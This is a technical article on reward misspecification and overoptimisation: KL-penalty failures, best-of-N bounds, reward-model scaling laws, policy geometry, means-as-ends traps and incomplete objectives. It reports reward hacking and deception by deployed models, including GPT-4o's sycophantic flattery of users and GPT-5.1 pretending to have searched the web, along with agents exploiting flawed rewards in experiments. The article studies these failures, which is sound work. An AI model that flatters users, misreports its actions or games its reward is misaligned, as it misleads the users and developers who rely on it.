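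Independent error can at worst waste the search, since the average U never falls below the baseline. Dependent error can do more damage if the outcomes that V overrates most are also worse than ordinary ones. In the model of Marklund and colleagues (2026), only a skilled agent with a wrong objective does serious damage. They also find that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. Outcomes therefore improve and then worsen as capability grows, as in the table for the rare flaw, but they worsen much more.

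### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence. For a new policy π and an original policy π₀,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced. The hope is that the policy stays close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate.

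Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the scores of the original policy's outputs are heavy-tailed. Some policies then combine an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence as small as you like. The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t and shift probability so that the policy produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t. The average score rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

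(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(V > t)),

where P(V > t) is the original chance of such a score. In a heavy tail this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the whole cost shrinks towards zero as t grows.

For example, suppose P(V > t) = 1/t³ and c = 5. With t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme output in one run out of 200, and its KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so in one run out of 200,000, and the divergence is about 0.00014 nats. The average score rises by at least 5 in both cases. If the scores were standard normal, raising the average by 5 would require a divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

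When KL is small, the average of a light-tailed true utility barely changes. For a standard normal U, it can rise by at most √(2 × KL), which is less than 0.02 in the example with t = 1,000,000. A developer would see an excellent average reward and a small KL, but the policy would be almost exactly as useful as before training. This does not require the error to be independent of the utility.

If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average U of the best penalised policy then rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

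The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would grow together under an ordinary penalty. They worry more about setups that hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse. The word "catastrophic" in their title overstates the result, which is that the policy ends up no better than the one it started from.

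Bounding the reward prevents this problem, but the bound may itself be an error in the objective. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and used the medium-sized one to score another 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for an ambiguous result for the medium-sized model on random tokens. They then searched for sequences that the medium-sized model scored too highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 7B-chat that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward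 by only about 0.02. These results are evidence of light tails in two reward models from 2024 or earlier. They can't exclude rare extremes among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed too.

### From the average error to the largest one

In best-of-N sampling, a common method, there is a limit to how much optimisation can magnify an average error. A model writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can only win if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. The average error at the chosen answer is therefore at most N times the original average error. The proof of the 2e bound uses the errors at only two outcomes, so the expected loss compared with the truly best of the N samples is at most 2N times the original average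 error.

With the rare flaw, the average error at the winner can come close to the limit. The flaw's average error is 0.001, so the limit for 1,000 options is 1, and the actual average error at the winner is 0.95. For 10,000 options the limit is 10 and the actual figure is 6.3, which is most of the way to the uniform error. From 10,000 options on, the limit is useless because no error in the example is larger than 10. With the normal noise, the limit for 1,000 options is 80, but the winner's score overstates its utility by only 0.03 on average.

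Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, describe the passage from average to maximum with a single formula. They study a softened version of best-of-N, which picks an answer at random from the N candidates with probability proportional to e^(βV). At β = 0 the reward model has no influence, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. They measure the reward model's error by

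(1/β) × log(average of e^(βE²)),

where the average runs over the original policy's answers. At β = 0 this tilted error equals the mean squared error, and as β goes to infinity it approaches the square of the largest error. For the two errors from the start of this section, it works out as follows.

| β | Tilted error, rare flaw | Tilted error, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
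| 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 91 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.011 |

The two objectives are indistinguishable at β = 0 and differ by a factor of about 9,000 at β = 1. (Normal noise has no largest value, so its tilted error also becomes infinite eventually, at β = 50.)

For ordinary best-of-N with a large N, Aminian and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

e × (√C₁ + √C₂),

where e is the largest error, and C₁ and C₂ are 1 divided by the original policy's chance of producing a top-scoring answer by V and by U respectively. Neither C can be less than 1, so this is never better than 2e and is usually much worse. For the softened method, the square root of the tilted error takes the place of e, and an extra term grows as β falls. These bounds are too loose to predict actual losses, but they explain why some softening can help when the largest error is far above the average one.

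Aminian and colleagues also ran a small test in which a billion-parameter language model wrote the answers and another language model judged their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can be optimal if N is chosen ideally and the original policy gives good answers enough probability, but that it suffers from reward hacking when N is large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies the same question using different definitions of error and performance.

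### The first measurements of overoptimisation

Measuring the rise and fall of true quality takes a very large number of quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

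The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model (this β is unrelated to the one in the tilted error). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the distance to its own such point. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d can be converted into a number of samples. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality would peak at about 1,400 samples and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they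 tested it up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times did not improve it. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

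Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL. It only made the policy stop earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same effect, so KL is a poor way to compare how much optimization pressure different methods apply.

Independent normal noise can't explain the fall. If it were the only error, a fixed fraction of every score would be real, and the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's failure on answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation. They found light tails,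 and independent errors would not do this harm when tails are light, so they concluded that the errors must depend on the utility.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences used as a substitute for the truth. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

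### Revisions in 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the original, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

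where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits the gain for the reason given above, that moving a normal average costs KL. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit. Extra data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 37%.

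Their experiment repeats Gao's design on a larger scale. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, the proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses. The peak gold gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula had an R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for plain log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The statistical test couldn't distinguish the first two formulas for the smallest proxy, but it favoured the square root of log M for the larger ones. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the peak gain grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

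Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. Their theorem explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the comparisons, which is the kind of adjusted estimate that Smith and Winkler recommended. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The gain falls in practice because real reward models aren't calibrated in this way for unusual answers.

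In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) directly tested whether a lower average error makes a better objective. They used short stories, whose quality no program can check. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, some immediately and others after reasoning in writing. The gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

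At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the writers trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Quality was measured in Elo points, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The writer trained by a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. The untrained version of that judge agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time, compared with 83% after training, but its writer had 542 points at the same late stage. Some reasoning judges taken from the middle of their training also made better objectives than the finished judges, which were more accurate.

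A judge's agreement with the gold model is averaged over a fixed set of stories, but the writer being trained soon produces stories unlike those in the set. As Raychev and colleagues point out, it matters where a judge disagrees with the gold model as well as how often. Their comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the problem, because they trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, so verdict-only proxies may share some of its quirks. A limited follow-up with a different judge of quality was inconclusive overall.

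## When a small change in the weights changes the best policy

Changing a weight in an objective often has no effect until the weight crosses a threshold and the best option changes. In the car example, the objective is w·c + (1 − w)·p, where w is the weight on clearance and the passengers would set w to 0.5. The car makes the smooth trip for every w below 0.75. Between 0.75 and about 0.86 it takes the slow trip, and above that it stops in the street. Moving w from 0.50 to 0.74 adds no regret, but moving it from 0.85 to 0.86 raises the regret from 1.0 to 3.5.

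### Policies as points, objectives as directions

Agents that act over many steps show the same kind of switch, and geometry explains why. For any policy, one can list the share of its time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The average reward per step is then

Σ share(s, a) × R(s, a),

summed over all states s and actions a. The list of shares is a point in space, and the objective R is a direction. The best policy is the point that lies farthest in that direction.

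Not every list of shares is achievable. Over the long run the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it, no share can be negative, and the shares must add up to 1. These constraints are linear, so the achievable points form a solid with flat faces and corners, called a convex polytope. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run averages. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a matching result, that the corners are exactly the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Policies that randomise lie elsewhere in the solid. Even a small problem can have a huge number of corners, since 100 states and five actions give 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

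At least one corner is always among the best points, and each corner is best for a whole range of directions. The agent's behaviour stays the same if the objective turns slightly within that range, but if it turns past the edge, the best point jumps to another corner, which may be far away and correspond to completely different behaviour.

A jump in behaviour isn't necessarily a large loss. Let a be the best point by the intended utility U and b the best point by the objective V. Since b scores at least as high as a by V, any advantage that a has by U must come from the error, so

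regret ≤ (length of the error arrow) × (distance between a and b).

If V is very close to U and the agent jumps between two corners, those corners must have almost the same value under U. A jump lowers U substantially when V was already some way from U, as with the car at w = 0.85, or when the error is large compared with the differences between achievable policies.

### Why optimisation helps first and hurts later

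In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use this picture to explain why true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. They measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their arrows, after removing any part of each arrow that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every reward. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

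Their explanation uses an idealised learner that starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In two dimensions, the learner is like a walker in a fenced field. Suppose the proxy rises towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east, 45° away. Each metre north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. The walker then reaches a straight fence that runs nearly east to west, and can raise the proxy further only by following the fence on a heading 80° west of north. Each metre along the fence adds 0.17 to the proxy but lowers the true reward by 0.57, because the heading is 125° away from north-east.

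The true reward can fall along a fence only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the fence. In the example, these angles are 45° and 10°. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the route. The learner therefore meets later fences more nearly head-on, so a fall becomes more likely the longer it continues. But a fall isn't certain, because if the true reward rose towards the north-west instead, following the same fence would raise it by 0.82 per metre.

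To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the second. They gradually increased the optimisation pressure, using two methods of making a policy less random. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

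That figure depends on the mixture of environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Most of the falls were also small. Regression lines in the 2023 preprint of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* imply that the average fall in the random environments, including runs with no fall, was roughly 1% to 3% of the range between the worst and best policies. As expected from the geometry, proxies at a larger angle produced larger falls (a correlation of 0.29), and the true reward peaked earlier. The number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions had a correlation of only −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, though the preprint calls this effect surprisingly significant.

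### A stopping rule and its price

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step won't lower any such reward if its angle from the proxy is at most 90° − θ, but beyond that angle it would lower at least one. The learner should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its gain on a straight, unobstructed path.

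With θ = 45°, the rule is to stop when another metre adds less than 0.71 to the proxy. At the fence a metre adds only 0.17, so the walker stops there, whether the true reward lies to the north-east or the north-west. If it lies to the north-west, stopping gives up a real gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the point on the route that is best in the worst case across all the possible true rewards.

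In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early often lost much of the true reward that could have been gained. The table gives the percentage lost for one of the two training methods. The other gave similar figures.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
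| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Among the runs in which the true reward would have fallen, a fitted line suggests that stopping early breaks even on average when the fall is about a fifth of the full range. The line accounts for only 23% of the variation, so the estimate is rough. Since most falls were much smaller than a fifth, stopping early makes sense mainly where a large fall would be unacceptable, which is also when Karwowski and colleagues recommend it.

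The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the result may be as bad as with no rule. The learner must also track how its policy's shares change from step to step, and in a large environment, estimating these changes may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

### Small angles and large flaws

Wentworth's argument about approximation and generalisation was a reply to this work. He objected that a limit on the angle assumes a good approximation, which the classic cases lack. In one of his examples, the British offered a bounty on dead snakes, and people farmed snakes to collect it. In another, Soviet factories that had to maximise the number of nails made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

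A co-author of the paper answered that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that nobody currently visits. Two rewards can look close on everything people do now and still be far apart by this measure. For instance, the bounty seemed to match its purpose while people only hunted wild snakes, but a comparison that included snake farms would have shown a large gap. On this view, the equal weighting partly captures whether a proxy generalises. The co-author conceded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that can estimate the distance, and that many of the quantities involved are hard to approximate.

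Another participant in the discussion found the equal weighting strange because two rewards could agree on a vast number of states that rarely occur and disagree on the few that matter.

A small angle between the true reward and the proxy does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among 10,000 actions, half of them truly worth 1 and half worth −1. The proxy matches the true reward for every action except one, which is worth −1 but has a proxy reward of 10. The angle between the two rewards is only 6.3°, yet an agent that maximises the proxy takes that action every time and gets the worst possible result.

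The stopping rule handles this case well if the designers know the angle. A learner that starts by choosing at random first abandons the bad actions that the proxy scores correctly, which raises its true average from 0 to 0.998. It can then raise its proxy score only by shifting towards the flawed action, which gains 9.0 per unit of distance. The rule for 6.3° requires at least 11.0, so the learner stops. But if the designers believed the angle was at most 5°, the rule would require only 8.8, and the learner would continue all the way to the flawed action. Designers who estimated the angle from 1,000 randomly chosen actions would miss the flaw about nine times in ten and conclude the angle was zero.

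The co-author's reply is right about the mathematics, since the theorem covers failures of generalisation as long as θ is correct. But Wentworth's objection still applies in practice, because finding a correct θ means finding where the proxy fails.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which a small change in the objective does as much damage as possible. At each step the agent can move or stay.

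| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with probability q, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The goal gives a large reward, but the agent can't stay there. To reach it, the agent must pass through the means, which is unpleasant, like an exam before a qualification. Let M = 20 and q = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. Its total reward is 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best achievable average.

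Now suppose that the objective credits the means with 1 instead of −1, perhaps because the designers wanted to encourage progress.

| Policy | Objective V per step | True reward U per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the means | 1 | −1 |

The agent goes to the means and stays there forever. It gets 1 per step under its own objective but −1 under the true one, which is the lowest average any policy can get.

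The three policies in the table are the corners of a triangle. Because the agent can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps, the triangle is so flat that "always move" is only slightly above the long edge joining the two ways of staying put. In the plane of this triangle, the wrong credit turns the objective by only about 5°, but a turn of 3° is enough to make the agent switch to the policy at the far corner.

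The trap depends on how often the agent can reach the goal. With q = 1/100, staying at the means is the best policy for any credit above about 0.2. Marklund and colleagues use q = 1/15 in their figure. The cycle then takes only 17 steps on average, and staying is best only if the credit exceeds 1.25, so a credit of 1 would do no harm.

The 2e bound still holds. The error is 2 at the means and zero elsewhere, so the regret can be at most 4, and the actual regret is 0.19 + 1 = 1.19. That is the whole gap between the best and worst achievable averages, so the bound of 4 rules out nothing. The error is a tenth of the goal's reward of 20, but more than ten times the 0.19 per step that the agent could earn.

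This gap can be arbitrarily wide. With M = 2,000 and q = 1/10,000, the best average is still about 0.2 per step, and a credit of just over 0.2 still traps the agent. The error is then 0.06% of the largest reward. Whether an error in a reward is small depends on how it compares with what whole policies can earn, which may be far less than the largest reward in the table.

Marklund and colleagues describe the general mistake as conflating reward with value. The value of a state includes all the reward the agent can expect from there on. In the example with M = 20 and q = 1/100, the means is worth 18.6 points more than the common state. That is almost as much as the goal, which is worth 19.8 more, because the goal is only one step away from the means. An objective that is 93% true reward and 7% value would trap the agent, but one with 6% value wouldn't. They prove that any share of value, however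 small, leads to the worst average if M is large enough and q is small enough.

Standard reward learning can produce this mixture. It assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the rewards along the way, but people often also consider where each stretch leads. Someone may choose vegetables for their future health, and the reward model may then score vegetables as if the person enjoyed the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps from the same starting point, the model learns each state's value instead of its reward.

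Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can easily return to states that can lead to high reward and give little themselves. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features. To finish a level, the agent must get past a ladder and fetch a key, and then the game ends. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model gave it reward for being close to success, so the trap can occur with a reward learned from people. However, the theorem about small shares covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that a real reward model would be an exact blend of reward and value.

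Designers can still encourage progress if they take the credit back. Suppose the agent receives 2 on arriving at the means and loses 2 on leaving it. It still loses 1 for each step it stays there, and a full cycle still earns 19. A theorem from 1999 shows that credits of this kind, whatever their size, don't change the ranking of policies. They also leave the angle at zero by Karwowski and colleagues' measure.

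### Changed weights in practice

Early experiments suggest that wrong weights are often harmless but occasionally cause a sudden change. In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine faulty rewards, four of which had the right considerations with the wrong weights. Only one of those four, in a traffic simulation that penalised lane changes too lightly, led to worse true results as the researchers used larger neural networks. In another, an Atari game, the agent lost true reward when it trained for longer. Of the five faulty rewards that measured something different or covered too small an area, four went wrong.

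The most vivid jump came from one of those five, which rewarded high average speed when the true goal included short commutes. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the other traffic kept moving fast while the car's passengers were stuck. In most environments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated across runs, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

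The researchers varied the agents' abilities rather than the weights. Their results show that a fixed error can suddenly become harmful as an agent improves, but not how wrong a weight has to be to cause harm.

In a much larger case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

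Training such a model combines several reward signals, and OpenAI explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

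Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Such tests can mislead because two small turns of the objective in the same direction add up to a larger one, and the best policy may change only when both are present. The combined model also did well in tests before its release, including trials with a few users. But those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so they were likely to share its bias towards agreeable answers. OpenAI released the model despite some expert testers saying that it felt slightly off.

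The case suggests that reweighting plausible signals can produce behaviour that the developer rejects, and that the usual tests may miss it. OpenAI published no weights, so the case can't show how small the change in them was. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update included changes to memory and fresher data too, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It is therefore unknown whether the behaviour jumped at a threshold or shifted gradually.

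A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, seems to have learned to treat using a web tool as an end in itself rather than a means of finding information, although the evidence is second-hand. According to an OpenAI account that Jayjader quotes in an online forum, a bug in training rewarded superficial use of the tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The quoted passage attributes most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release to this habit, but doesn't give the size of the reward.

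The best-documented case is also the least serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

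OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with these words. This evidence is more direct than in the GPT-4o case because it identifies both the reward and the feature that the reward overrated.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied. According to OpenAI, some outputs with creature words became training examples for later models, which made those models more likely to use the words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Correcting an objective therefore doesn't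 immediately correct the models and data that the old one has already shaped.

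## When the objective leaves out something of value

Leaving a consideration out of an objective amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claimed that a single omission could remove nearly everything worth having from the future, even if the rest of the objective were correct. People have disputed this claim ever since, and a mathematical model from 2020 makes part of it precise.

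### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. A second mind pursues the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it were making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three values for which losing just one would destroy most of the future's expected worth.

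Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. The essay gives little of the argument, and he says it relies on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. He does sketch why a very intelligent machine wouldn't restore a missing value by itself. In his view, the human kind of boredom is a quirk of evolution, and most possible optimisers would explore only as long as exploring is useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

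His best-known comparison comes from *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which summarises the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Getting a goal system 90% right doesn't yield 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to him. MIRI separates this from the claim that human values are complex, meaning that even their shortest full description is long. Complexity alone wouldn't make them fragile, since an encyclopaedia is also long, but losing one article does little harm to the rest.

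The 2013 summary also changes the boredom example to an alien species that feels boredom much more weakly than humans do and might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows that it makes a large difference whether boredom is missing or only weak.

Suppose there are 1,000 moments to fill and 1,000 possible experiences, each worth between 9 and 10 the first time. The intended utility function halves the value of an experience with each repeat, so the best plan is to have every experience once, for a total of about 9,500. An optimiser whose objective leaves out boredom fills all 1,000 moments with the best experience, which scores 10,000 under its objective. The true utility is about 20, because the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … approaches 20.

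| Drop in value per repeat, by the objective | Different experiences chosen | True utility | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 1,000 | 9,500 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,500 | 100% |
| 1% | about 400 | about 6,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | about 44 | about 860 | 9% |
| None | 1 | 20 | 0.2% |

Boredom that is five times too weak does no harm here, because even the best experience is worth only 9 the second time, no more than the worst new one. Nearly all the value is lost when boredom is 5,000 times too weak. If the best experience were far better than the rest, smaller errors would do harm. This calculation therefore doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's original example, but the 2013 version holds only if "much lower" means lower by a very large factor.

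MIRI adds that the aliens might vary the pixel colours slightly between replays, which points to a different error. An objective could include boredom at full strength but count a change of colour as a new experience. The optimiser would then replay the same experience in 1,000 shades, and the result would be about as bad as if the objective had left boredom out.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

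Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) formalize the claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person, whom they call the principal, values L attributes of the world, but the objective given to an AI system includes only some of them. The model has five assumptions.

- The intended utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state of the world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures the resources that the state uses. C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
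- Each attribute has a floor, a value it can't fall below.
- The objective V depends on fewer than L attributes, rises with each of them, and never changes.
- The optimiser may take any path through feasible states, as long as V eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

They prove in their first theorem that if the optimiser settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one of them is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly doesn't affect V but frees some resources, and spending these on an attribute that V does count raises V, so the optimiser hasn't settled yet. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the same intuition, that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

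That isn't always harmful, since an omitted attribute may matter so little that the person would happily trade it away. By the second theorem, harm is certain if a particular set of states is compact for every level of utility u. The set contains every state that the resource limit allows (ignoring the floors) and that has a U of at least u. A compact set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded. In practice, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without either running out of resources or pushing utility below u.

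Suppose the condition holds. Then for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, optimisation ends with U at or below u if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof has four steps.

- Among the allowed states with a U of at least u, some state has the highest V, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set.
- From that state, lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that V counts. If the floor is low enough to permit this, the new state is feasible and has a higher V.
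- The highest feasible V is therefore greater than any V available with a U of at least u.
- An optimiser that gets close enough to the top of V must have left all the states with a U of at least u behind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete objective for which the optimiser can raise V to its upper limit while U keeps returning to some fixed level.

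Neth gives an example of such an escape. Let x + y ≤ 5, let U = x + 2y, and let the objective V count only y. The optimiser drives x to its floor, but each unit of x it gives up allows another unit of y, which adds twice as much to U. Maximising V therefore also maximises U, and lowering the floor on x improves the result. Omitting y instead of x is harmful. If the objective counts only x and neither attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser ends with a U of 5 when 10 was possible.

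Trade-offs go bad in general when an attribute gives diminishing returns or becomes more expensive as it grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these in a quantity they call sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that U and C are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and that each attribute's marginal cost never drops below some positive number.

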